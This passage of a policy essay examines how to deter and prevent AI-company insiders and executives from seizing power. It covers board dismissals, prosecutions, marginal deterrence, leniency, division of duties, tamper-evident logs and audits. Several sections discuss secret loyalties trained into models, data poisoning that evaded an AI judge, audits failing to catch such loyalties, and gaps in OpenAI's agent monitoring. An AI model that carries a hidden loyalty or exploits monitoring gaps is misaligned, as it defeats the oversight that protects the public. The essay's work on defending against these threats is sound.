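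| Left the industry | 27% | 9% |

Individual companies were fairly strict about misconduct, but nearly three quarters of the offenders were still advising clients a year later. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Offenders who changed companies tended to join ones that paid less, employed more people with records and were less likely to fire anyone for new misconduct.

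The financial industry rehires dismissed advisers even though their disciplinary records are public. If AI companies did the same, dismissal would remove an insider's access to one project but might send them to another with weaker controls. An AI company deciding whether to hire a researcher may have no such record to consult, especially if the previous employer let the researcher resign quietly to avoid a scandal.

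### Five days at OpenAI

A chief executive is the insider with the most access and usually the one the fewest people can dismiss. In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI and could legally dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board's six members were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Altman held no shares in OpenAI directly, so dismissal threatened his position and reputation but little of his wealth.

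On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They did not accuse him of trying to seize control. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

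Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors. In March 2024 a law firm's review blamed the dismissal on a breakdown of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to stop them. Sutskever also called the process rushed and the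 board inexperienced, and said he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the decision.

Altman's dismissal was ineffective as a punishment because it lasted only five days. It was no more effective at cutting off his access, because Microsoft offered him a new laboratory with ample computing power before the weekend was over. Sutskever's testimony that he waited a year for a board that might act suggests that dismissal may also come too late. An insider who needed twelve months to carry out a plan could have finished it by then.

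### Who could dismiss a chief executive now

Boards still have the formal power to dismiss chief executives, but at several leading companies somebody else can replace the board.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Main obstacle to dismissing the leader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation, since October 2025 | At the restructuring, the foundation and the company had nearly the same directors, including Altman |
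| Meta | Shareholders | The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | Shareholders | Its two founders together control about half of the votes, though neither is chief executive |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven; the founders can elect three | The founders and employees may be able to decide who fills the fourth seat |

At Meta, Zuckerberg could use his votes to remove directors who had dismissed him, so the threat of dismissal hardly restrains him. Google's chief executive is easier to remove, because the founders and the board can do it together, but the founders would be as hard to overrule as Zuckerberg is.

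凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group meant to keep the company to its mission, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders hold a special class of stock with 50.1 per cent of the shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three directors. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, those votes follow the ordinary shareholders', so a chief executive who lost the other founders' support would lose the protection of those votes.

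If the founders' three directors back the chief executive, the trust's four directors could dismiss him only if they all agreed. One of the four is a "designated" director. If the trust chooses a new person for that seat, or removes the holder without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can object and let the company's employees decide. With the employees' support, the founders' side could therefore end up with four votes out of seven. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, presumably by this route. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely.

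A vacant board seat could also help the chief executive keep his job. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported in October that one of the trust's four seats was vacant and that, under the rules before the listing, the chief executive broke ties. If those rules still applied and the six remaining directors split evenly over dismissing him, he could break the tie in his own favor, unless he had to abstain.

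### Whether staff can keep their veto

The revolt at OpenAI can also be taken as reassuring, because it suggests that staff are a stronger check on a leader than any board. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the employees got him reinstated within five days because the company was worth little without them. They could presumably also force out a chief executive who tried to use the company's AI against the public.

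That is probably true when staff agree and have time to act, but their financial stake in the company also influences what they agree on. In November 2023 the crisis at OpenAI threatened a share sale that employees were waiting for, which valued the company at about $86 billion. Anthropic's staff have more money at stake. If dismissing a popular chief executive cut the share price by 10 per cent, they would lose about $23 billion, or more than $4 million each. They might accept that loss to stop an obvious crime, but they would want strong evidence first, and early signs of a secret loyalty would rarely provide it.

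Automation would weaken employees' bargaining power whatever their motives. In the OpenAI letter, about 91 per cent of the workforce threatened to leave. If AI had been doing nine tenths of the company's work, the same walkout would have removed only about 9 per cent of the work. Altman's supporters would have had much less bargaining power, and so would employees trying to stop a leader's wrongdoing.

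A board might then find it easier to dismiss a chief executive, since the company could keep running without the people who wanted to leave with him. But this would help only if the AI workforce obeyed the board. If the systems obeyed the chief executive personally, he could ignore the vote, lock the directors out and keep running the company. Besides the legal right to cancel his access, the board would need people he could not fire who were able to do it.

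Voting rights may not protect the staff's influence either. Anthropic's 5,300 employees could now settle a dispute over a decisive board seat with their votes. But if AI replaced all but fifty of them, and the chief executive chose which fifty to keep, he might also be choosing who could vote on that seat.

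## Prosecution, and why it must come early

An employer can cancel an insider's access, but only the state can search their home, seize a private server or hold them in custody before a trial. Prosecutors can therefore act against a former employee who left with a copy of the model, or a chief executive whom no board can remove. But they need a crime to charge, and the case has to get to court while the courts still function.

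### Charges an insider might face

Two American laws cover most crimes by technology insiders. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes the theft of trade secrets, with heavier penalties if the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes hacking and deliberate damage to computers. Banerjee and Aarne think the first law clearly applies when an insider works with a foreign government. They expect prosecutors to use the second in other cases, but as far as they know, nobody has tested it against employees who subvert a model using access the company gave them.

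Existing law may not cover an engineer who trains a secret loyalty into a model. The engineer steals nothing, because the model never leaves the company, and is not obviously a hacker either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he had the right to use the database and only his purpose was improper. An engineer whose job includes editing training data could make the same defence.

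The part of the Act about damage looks more promising. In 2025 an Ohio jury convicted Davis Lu, a software developer at the manufacturer Eaton, of damaging his employer's computers. He had planted code that checked whether his account was still active and locked out thousands of colleagues when the company removed him. His job gave him access to the systems but no right to sabotage them. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

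Lu's code did obvious harm, whereas a secretly loyal model might work perfectly for everybody until the person it was loyal to needed it. The Act counts any impairment of a program's integrity as damage, which might be enough to cover such a model. Prosecutors would find it harder to show that the tampering was unauthorised if the chief executive had ordered it, since he could say he had authorised it.

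| What the insider does | Likely American charge | Maximum prison term per count | Main difficulty for prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a model for a foreign government | Economic espionage | 15 years | Proving whom the insider meant to benefit |
| Copies a model for another company | Theft of trade secrets | 10 years | Proving that the files were valuable secrets |
| Trains a secret loyalty into a model | Damage to a protected computer | 10 years | Proving damage, and that nobody had authorised it |
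| Sells the army a model with a hidden backdoor | Wire fraud | 20 years | Proving that the seller knew about it |
| Plots to overthrow the government by force | Seditious conspiracy | 20 years | Finding a second human conspirator |
| Takes part in a rebellion | Rebellion | 10 years | Bringing the case before the rebellion succeeds |

Under American law, the maximum prison sentence for rebellion is no longer than the one for stealing a trade secret, although the worst cases might also count as treason, which is punishable by death. Older laws like these are hard to apply to a plot that needs only one person, because a leader whose only helpers are AI systems has probably not conspired with anyone in the legal sense.

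South Korean law may have a similar problem. When a court convicted the former president Yoon Suk Yeol of insurrection, it found both an intent to subvert the constitution and a "riot", according to JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison* (2026). Surrounding a parliament with combat robots would probably count as a riot, but lawyers might dispute whether taking control by quietly turning the army's software against its commanders would.

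### Engineers in court

The best-known prosecution of an AI insider ended in a sentence of less than a year. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the files described the hardware and software Google uses to train large AI models. Ding founded a company in China before he left Google. He told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. His lawyer told the jury that being a bad employee "is not a crime".

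In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, which carried maximum sentences totaling 175 years. A federal prosecutor quoted in Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) said the verdict showed that such theft "will not go unpunished".

The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. He saw no sign at the trial that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the Chinese government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding on the remaining counts to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.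 The State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The statutes allow decades in prison for such a theft, but an engineer who followed Ding's case would expect about a year, coming more than four years after the first file was copied. Other thieves have received longer sentences. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to one count after taking more than 3,600 files, including technology for detecting missile launches.

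A convicted insider may also never serve his sentence. Calcalist describes the case of Anthony Levandowski, a co-founder of Google's self-driving car division, who copied 9.7 gigabytes of confidential files before leaving in 2016 to start his own company. He pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and in August 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it.

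The case at OpenAI moved much faster. Prosecutors accuse an engineer of hiding a microphone behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September 2026. Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device on 30 September and used its own AI models to help trace it. The company said it had no sign that he had taken model weights or source code. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors say he had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison.

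A judge at first refused him bail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). By late November he was free on bond (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). The dispute over bail illustrates how much the chance of punishment depends on keeping the accused in the United States, because a suspect who gets home to a country that will not extradite him has little to fear from an American court.

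These cases all concern secrets or surveillance. None of the engineers was accused of trying to take power, so a prosecutor who suspected an AI insider of that would have no similar case to follow.

### Whether leaders go to prison

Leaders have allies, lawyers and sometimes influence over the prosecutors, so c, the chance of punishment after failure, may be much lower for them than for an engineer. As with the chance of prison in ordinary crime, c is found by multiplying the chances of each step. Suppose somebody notices 80 per cent of failed attempts, prosecutors bring charges in 70 per cent of those cases, courts convict in 80 per cent of the trials, and 60 per cent of the sentences survive later governments. Then c is about 27 per cent. An insider who would gain twice what a court could take away would try with only a 12 per cent chance of success, compared with 33 per cent if punishment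 after failure were certain.

Yoon's case suggests that c can be high even for a president. On 3 December 2024 he declared martial law, and armed soldiers and police blockaded parliament. Lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal it within hours (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The following month he became the first sitting South Korean president to face arrest and indictment. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to life in prison, although the prosecutor had demanded death.

 

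Associated Press' *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) reports that the judge found Yoon had tried to establish unchecked power for a "considerable" time. Yoon has appealed the life sentence. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year term, which is now final. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence in a third case from 30 years to 23. He had sent drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. Yonhap's *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the same court gave his defence minister 23 years and the head of military counterintelligence 10.

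None of this deterred Yoon, though any president it did deter would never have been tried. He may also have remembered how the case against General Chun Doo-hwan ended. Chun seized power in 1979 and 1980 and ruled until 1988. In 1995 prosecutors declined to charge him, arguing that a successful coup could not be punished. Parliament then passed a special law, and in 1996 a court sentenced him to death. An appeals court reduced the sentence to life imprisonment, and the government pardoned him in December 1997, after about two years in custody.

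Chun's case counts against premise 4, that success removes the people who would punish the seizure, because he seized power and still went to prison. But he had given up office first, which a ruler with an obedient AI army might never have to do.

In September 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months for plotting to stay in power after losing the 2022 election. He denied the charges. The former heads of the army and air force had testified that they refused to join. Brazilian law defines the crime as trying to depose the government, so a failed plot is still a complete offence. Bolsonaro began his sentence that November, and within weeks Congress and President Lula were disputing a bill to shorten it.

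Courts convicted most of the people charged over the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 of those charged. One of them, Enrique Tarrio, the former leader of the Proud Boys, had served less than three years of a 22-year sentence for seditious conspiracy. Someone thinking of helping a politician seize power might conclude that any punishment would last only until that politician or an ally next won an election.

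Immunity can prevent a trial. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. They have none for private acts, but courts may not consider a president's motives when deciding which acts are official. Trump had been charged with trying to overturn the 2020 election, which he denied doing. Prosecutors dropped the case before it reached a jury because he won the 2024 election.

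Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would protect a president who organised a military coup to stay in power. The majority thought such warnings greatly exaggerated what it had decided. A president who ordered military AI systems to keep him in office could at least argue for immunity, since commanding the armed forces is an official duty.

The chief executive of an AI company has no such immunity, but a president could pardon them for any federal crime, as Levandowski's case suggests. An executive who plotted with a president might therefore expect c to be close to zero. State prosecutors could still bring charges, because a presidential pardon covers only federal offences.

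### Keeping a heavier penalty in reserve

Imposing life imprisonment for the first sign of a plot to seize control could leave plotters with little reason to stop there. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 and so may as well take $5,000. A heavier penalty for the larger theft would give him a reason to stop at the smaller one. Economists call this effect marginal deterrence, and it disappears once the smaller theft carries the maximum penalty.

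Suppose an insider values control at 200, would lose 100 from the worst punishment, and has already planted a secret loyalty. Continuing has a 30 per cent chance of success, and failure is certain to bring the worst punishment, so continuing is worth 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100 = −10. The insider could instead remove the secret loyalty and say nothing, with a 40 per cent chance that investigators later find traces of it. If planting it already carries the worst punishment, stopping is worth 0.4 × −100 = −40, so the insider continues. If planting it carries a penalty of only 20, stopping is worth −8, so the insider stops.

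Mookherjee and Png developed this idea in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (1994), which models offenders who choose how much harm to do. In their analysis, penalties should rise with the seriousness of the act instead of all being set at the maximum. Stigler adds that the state pursues serious offenders more tenaciously, so the chance of punishment also rises with the seriousness of the crime. This is less of a deterrent to seizing control, because fewer independent officials may be left to pursue the plot as it advances.

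Lighter penalties for early steps also make planting the backdoor less frightening. The lighter penalty in the example gives an insider who is having second thoughts a reason to stop, but it might encourage another insider to begin. The larger effect depends on how many plotters would ever reconsider, which nobody knows.

### Punishing the first steps

The law often punishes dangerous acts before they hurt anyone. A drunk driver commits a crime even if he gets home safely. Shavell's *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) compares intervention before a dangerous act, after the act and after the harm. Waiting for harm works poorly if the offender could never pay for it or would probably escape punishment, and both are true of a seizure of control. Shavell's earlier article on attempts explains that punishing attempts also exposes offenders to the penalty on more occasions, which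 matters when the penalty cannot be raised.

Ordinary attempt law may still apply too late to stop an AI insider. American courts usually require proof that the defendant intended the full crime and had taken a substantial step towards it. An engineer who switched off the logs on a training run could say the logs were slowing it down, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the real aim was to rule the country. If tampering with required logs were itself an offence, the engineer's motive would not matter.

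Yoon's trials suggest how useful such modest offences can be to prosecutors. His seven-year sentence became final in July, while his life sentence for insurrection was still under appeal. The shorter sentence was for bypassing his cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and later destroying it, and using his guards to resist arrest. The drone flights took place around October 2024, two months before martial law, but prosecutors did not bring charges until November 2025. If investigators had uncovered the flights at once, they might have stopped the whole plan.

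A serious objection to relying on penalties for early steps is that even a small step towards an enormous prize can be worth too much to an insider for any penalty to outweigh. If switching off a log adds one chance in a thousand of success, it is worth a thousandth of G to the insider. For someone who would gain 100 times S, that is a tenth of S, so with a 50 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty for tampering would have to exceed a fifth of S. For someone who would gain a million times S, the same step is worth 1,000 times S, and no penalty could outweigh it.

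However, early steps differ from the final one in two ways. The courts are still working, so an insider can be punished for tampering even if the tampering succeeds, and discovery ends the plan. Suppose the insider who would gain 100 times S already has a 5 per cent chance of seizing control, which is worth 5 × S. A step with a 50 per cent chance of discovery carries an expected loss of half that, or 2.5 × S, for a gain of 0.1 × S, so it isn't worth taking even without a penalty. Unlike a prison sentence, this loss grows with the prize, so it would also deter the insider who would gain a million times S.

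That restraint works only if the plan can succeed without the illegal step. If the insider cannot succeed without turning off the logs, even a 50 per cent risk of discovery is better than giving up. The law cannot deter this person, but investigators can still catch them half the time, and the risk of being caught grows with each illegal step. If a plot needs ten such steps and each has a 20 per cent chance of discovery, investigators will uncover it about 89 per cent of the time.

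It therefore matters a great deal which steps the law prohibits. Training a secret loyalty is the most obvious candidate, but it may be the hardest to prove. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned training data even after researchers told it exactly how the poisoning worked. In another attack, the data contained neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. It is much easier to show a jury that a section of a tamper-proof log is missing.

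A law against secret loyalties would also need an exception for research, because safety researchers deliberately train backdoors into models to learn how to detect them. The exception could require them to register the experiment with somebody outside the project and keep the model out of use, so that the crime would be concealment. To work against executives, the law would have to rule out permission from anyone inside the company as a defence, which would close the gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

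Careless engineers will sometimes break logging rules without meaning to seize power. Stigler points out that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence, because obeying the law then gives people less protection from punishment. A first unexplained breach might therefore lead to a fine and a loss of access, with prison for those who hide what they did.

### Leniency for people who turn back

Punishing early steps heavily can give plotters less reason to stop. A government could reduce this problem by keeping a severe penalty for insiders it catches and offering a much lighter one to those who confess first.

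Kaplow and Shavell studied this kind of offer in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a polluter has a 20 per cent chance of paying a $1 million fine, an expected cost of $200,000. If the government charges slightly less than $200,000 to polluters who report themselves, they will confess. Polluting still costs almost as much as before, so the offer barely weakens deterrence, and the government saves the cost of finding the polluters.

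A plotter is harder to tempt into confessing, because he or she can still go on with the crime. If planting a backdoor carries the maximum penalty, the insider with the 30 per cent chance of success expects to lose 40 by quietly stopping. A reduced penalty of 39 for confessing would satisfy Kaplow and Shavell's rule. But the expected loss from going on is only 10, so the penalty for confessing would have to be below 10. If the chance of success rises to 60 per cent, the insider expects to gain 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = 80 by going on. Even a full pardon would not then persuade the insider to stop, so leniency, like punishment, has to come early.

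An insider could exploit such a generous offer by planting a backdoor, seeing how the plan developed, and confessing only if the odds turned bad. The government could limit this by requiring people who confess to reveal everything and give up their access permanently. Existing law is inconsistent about whether to excuse people who back out of a crime. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, gives a full defence to someone who voluntarily abandons an attempt, but federal courts have generally refused to recognise this defence.

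Leniency is more powerful against groups. In 1993 the US Justice Department promised immunity to the first company to report a price-fixing cartel before an investigation began. The economist Nathan Miller found in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) that the authorities discovered more cartels soon after the change, and then fewer than before it. This pattern suggests that detection had improved and that fewer companies were forming cartels as a result, whereas a fall alone could have meant that cartels had become better at hiding.

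The same offer could divide a plot to seize control. Suppose each of two conspirators expects the plot to be worth 10 if both keep quiet. Whoever confesses first goes free, and the other loses 100. If one thinks the other will confess with probability x, keeping quiet is worth 10(1 − x) − 100x, which is negative once x passes about 9 per cent. A little distrust is enough to make confession the safer choice, and each knows that the other is making the same calculation.

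A plotter with no human accomplices has nobody to distrust in this way, so x is zero. Prosecutors cannot offer an AI system its freedom in return for evidence, and a secretly loyal system would presumably ignore the offer anyway. Dr Reeves's AI systems had replaced his researchers before he planted his backdoor, so prosecutors could tempt only Reeves himself, and their offer would have to reach him while he still thought he would probably fail.

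## Prevention when a single failure cannot be undone

Even if early prosecution and leniency stopped most plots, a few insiders would still try to seize control. Governments normally accept some crime. A city tolerates some car theft because stopping the last few thefts would cost more than the cars are worth, and the police can learn from each failure. But after a successful seizure of control, nobody could apply the lesson.

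### A small risk across 200 people

Suppose 200 insiders have enough access to attempt a seizure. Even after the threat of punishment has deterred everyone it can, each insider has a 0.1 per cent chance of trying in any one year. The chance that none of them tries that year is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of at least one attempt is about 18 per cent. If prevention stops 95 per cent of attempts, the chance that somebody succeeds is about 1 per cent a year.

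| Insiders with access | Yearly chance that each one tries | Attempts stopped | Chance of a success in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% | None | 18% | 86% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 95% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 0.08% | 95% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 99% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The third row shows the effect of deterring a fifth of the remaining attempts, roughly the deterrent effect Berger and Lee found when American whistleblower rewards began to threaten companies with exposure for fraud. This helps, but much less than either raising the share of attempts stopped from 95 to 99 per cent or giving access to 20 people instead of 200.

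Nobody knows the true rate of attempts, and the table treats all insiders as equally easy to stop. Suppose instead that the controls stop 99 per cent of attempts by 199 members of staff but cannot stop the chief executive, who is no more likely than the others to make an attempt. The staff would then account for a risk of about 0.2 per cent a year and the chief executive for another 0.1 per cent, a third of the total.

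### Why economists leave some crime undeterred

*A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Shavell, 2014) works out when it is worth tolerating crime. People in the model live for two periods and can commit one crime in each. In the main example, an offender gains 10 from a crime and loses 20 for each period in prison. An older person has only one period left to lose, so deterring everyone takes a 50 per cent chance of punishment (0.5 × 20 = 10). A young person could lose both periods and the gain from a second crime, a total of 50, so a 20 per cent chance is enough to deter them.

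Now suppose each crime causes harm of 40, or 30 after subtracting the offender's gain. Light policing costs 20 and gives a 20 per cent chance of punishment, while heavy policing costs 70 and gives a 50 per cent chance. With one young person and one old person, the total cost to society is 60 with no policing, 50 with light policing and 70 with heavy policing. Light policing is best, even though the older person will offend.

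If the harm from each crime rises, heavy policing still costs 70, because nobody offends. Light policing becomes more expensive, because society bears the harm from the older person's crime. Once the harm passes 60, deterring everyone is cheaper. Shavell shows that, in general, if the harm is great enough, society should pay to fully deter anyone whom a possible punishment could deter.

In the example, nothing would deter a person who gained more than 40 from a crime, because two periods in prison would cause them only 40 of suffering. Imprisoning such a person is useful only for incapacitation. Holding them for both periods causes a total loss of 50, including their suffering and the state's expenses. If their next crime would gain them 50 and do 1,000 of harm, preventing it avoids a net loss of 950. Incapacitation also works when few offenders are caught. Catching one in ten prevents a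 tenth of the second crimes, whereas a 10 per cent chance of prison deters nobody in the example.

However, the offenders Shavell considers go to prison only after a first crime. If that crime is an irreversible seizure of control, incapacitation has to come before it, when there is no proof that anyone is guilty and usually no suspect. A company can hardly suspend everyone who might one day be tempted, but it can design jobs so that nobody has enough access to seize control alone. These limits apply to all staff, so the company does not have to judge who is honest.

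### Whether blocked offenders go elsewhere

Criminologists call this approach situational crime prevention. It changes the circumstances that make a crime easy, rather than the offender's character or the penalty. The usual objection is that offenders will find another target.

West Germany accidentally tested that objection in 1980, when it introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet. A thief who had not brought a helmet now risked being stopped within minutes. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) found that motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose by only about 6,000. Most of the people who stopped stealing motorcycles seem to have wanted one only when it was easy to take.

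*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. It found signs that crime had moved in about a quarter of the comparisons. In another quarter, crime also fell in places or at times that the measure did not cover. Where crime moved, the increase was usually smaller than the reduction.

These studies mostly concern people with modest aims and many alternatives. An insider who wants control of powerful AI has fewer alternatives, because only a handful of projects have the strongest models, and someone blocked at one company would have to win the trust of another. But such a person may care enough to spend years looking for a second route through the first company. Controls that cover only one route would probably do little to stop them.

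### Lessons from nuclear sites

Nuclear facilities have long had to guard against insiders who could do irreparable harm. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), by two specialists in nuclear security, collects failures from nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies. In every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, the thief was an insider or had an insider's help.

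Vetting did not prevent these crimes. Leonid Smirnov was a trusted, longtime employee of the Russian plant from which he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Bunn and Sagan note that in many cases outside the nuclear industry, employees gave no sign of dishonesty until long after they were hired. So an AI company that screens its recruits carefully could still employ somebody who becomes dangerous once the models become powerful.

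Leaders sometimes waive protections against insiders for reasons that seem good at the time. In 1984, after Indira Gandhi's government attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. Gandhi, then India's prime minister, refused because it would damage her reputation for treating all religions equally. Two of the guards killed her that October. Most of her Sikh guards were presumably loyal, and she had a decent reason for not wanting to judge them by their religion. A rule that guards of any background could be with her only in groups of three or more would have avoided the insult of singling out Sikhs.

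### Dividing the work

Forethought recommends splitting model development between teams, so that the people who choose the training data do not also run the training or test the result. It wants separate human teams to control these stages even after AI can do all the work. Several people should also review any code used in development. An engineer who wanted to plant a secret loyalty would then have to get help from other teams or deceive them.

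Approval by several people works on the same principle. If each approver has an independent 10 per cent chance of letting an improper request through, two approvers reduce the chance to 1 per cent and three to 0.1 per cent. But suppose that in one company in ten the approvers do whatever the chief executive wants. The average chance that two approvers let the chief executive's improper request through is then about 11 per cent, and adding a third lowers it only to about 10 per cent.

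Two-person rules tend not to restrain the most senior insider. Two American officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, so neither can start a war alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

Requiring two people for a dangerous action can also fail, because both may be coerced or may conspire. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where it took two managers to open the vault. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves took the managers' families hostage to force both managers to cooperate. In one database of insider crimes, about 10 per cent involved a conspiracy, yet none of the nuclear security experts in a later survey considered a group of insiders a highly credible threat. When an AI project decides how many approvals a dangerous action needs, it should assume that two colleagues may act together,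 willingly or under duress.

A chief executive could get around a division of duties by merging the teams, appointing friends as approvers, or replacing the teams and approvers with AI systems. At least one approver should therefore be someone the executive cannot appoint, dismiss or pay, such as an outside auditor. That person also needs practical control, such as holding part of a cryptographic key required to release an unrestricted model. An executive with an obedient AI workforce can ignore an approver whose only power is to object in writing.

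### Records that show tampering

A project can record every change to a model and every use of it in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Forethought also suggests calculating a short code, or digital fingerprint, from the whole model file immediately after training and storing copies of the code in several safe places. If somebody later changes the model, its new fingerprint won't match the stored one. This would not reveal a loyalty planted during training, because the model would already contain it when the fingerprint was taken.

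A senior insider can usually order staff to stop keeping records. Erasing old records is harder if the system sends copies to outsiders as soon as it creates them, and the outsiders would have a warning if the copies suddenly stopped. An executive who claimed that security required a secret training run would have to make that claim to those outsiders.

These records are useful only if someone checks them properly. Bunn and Sagan describe tests of 120 types of seal meant to show whether anyone had opened a container. The testers defeated all 120, in about five minutes on average, without being detected by the usual inspections. At a Russian nuclear institute, staff turned off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work in the building next door kept setting it off, so every insider knew which day a theft was least likely to be detected.

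AI companies have similar problems with the systems that monitor their AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July 2026. OpenAI has since said that it has patched all the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but METR, the evaluation group that published the findings, had not checked this when Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) appeared. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which automated monitors flag suspicious behaviour to human responders. The system's main purpose is to catch AI that disobeys the company, so an agent that carries out an executive's improper order may look well behaved.

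### Auditors from outside

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration's AI task force has since met the companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

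Outside auditors are harder for an executive to control than employees, but the company still hires them. Under a voluntary accord, the company could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one or withdraw from the accord. An auditor would be more independent if a regulator appointed it, or if the company had to explain dismissing it to the government and the public. It would be most useful if it could examine how the company treats its own leaders, including any exemptions they have given themselves.

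Auditors' access matters as much as their independence. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that testing from outside rarely detected secret loyalties in models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In 2025, Forethought recommended giving auditors access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and its change history. It reasoned that planting a secret loyalty may take very specific techniques, which are much easier to spot with full access to the code and data. If a company will not give outsiders full access, Forethought suggests that an internal team do the fullest audit and outsiders do a more limited one. That arrangement would catch a dishonest engineer, but the internal team would still answer to the chief executive.

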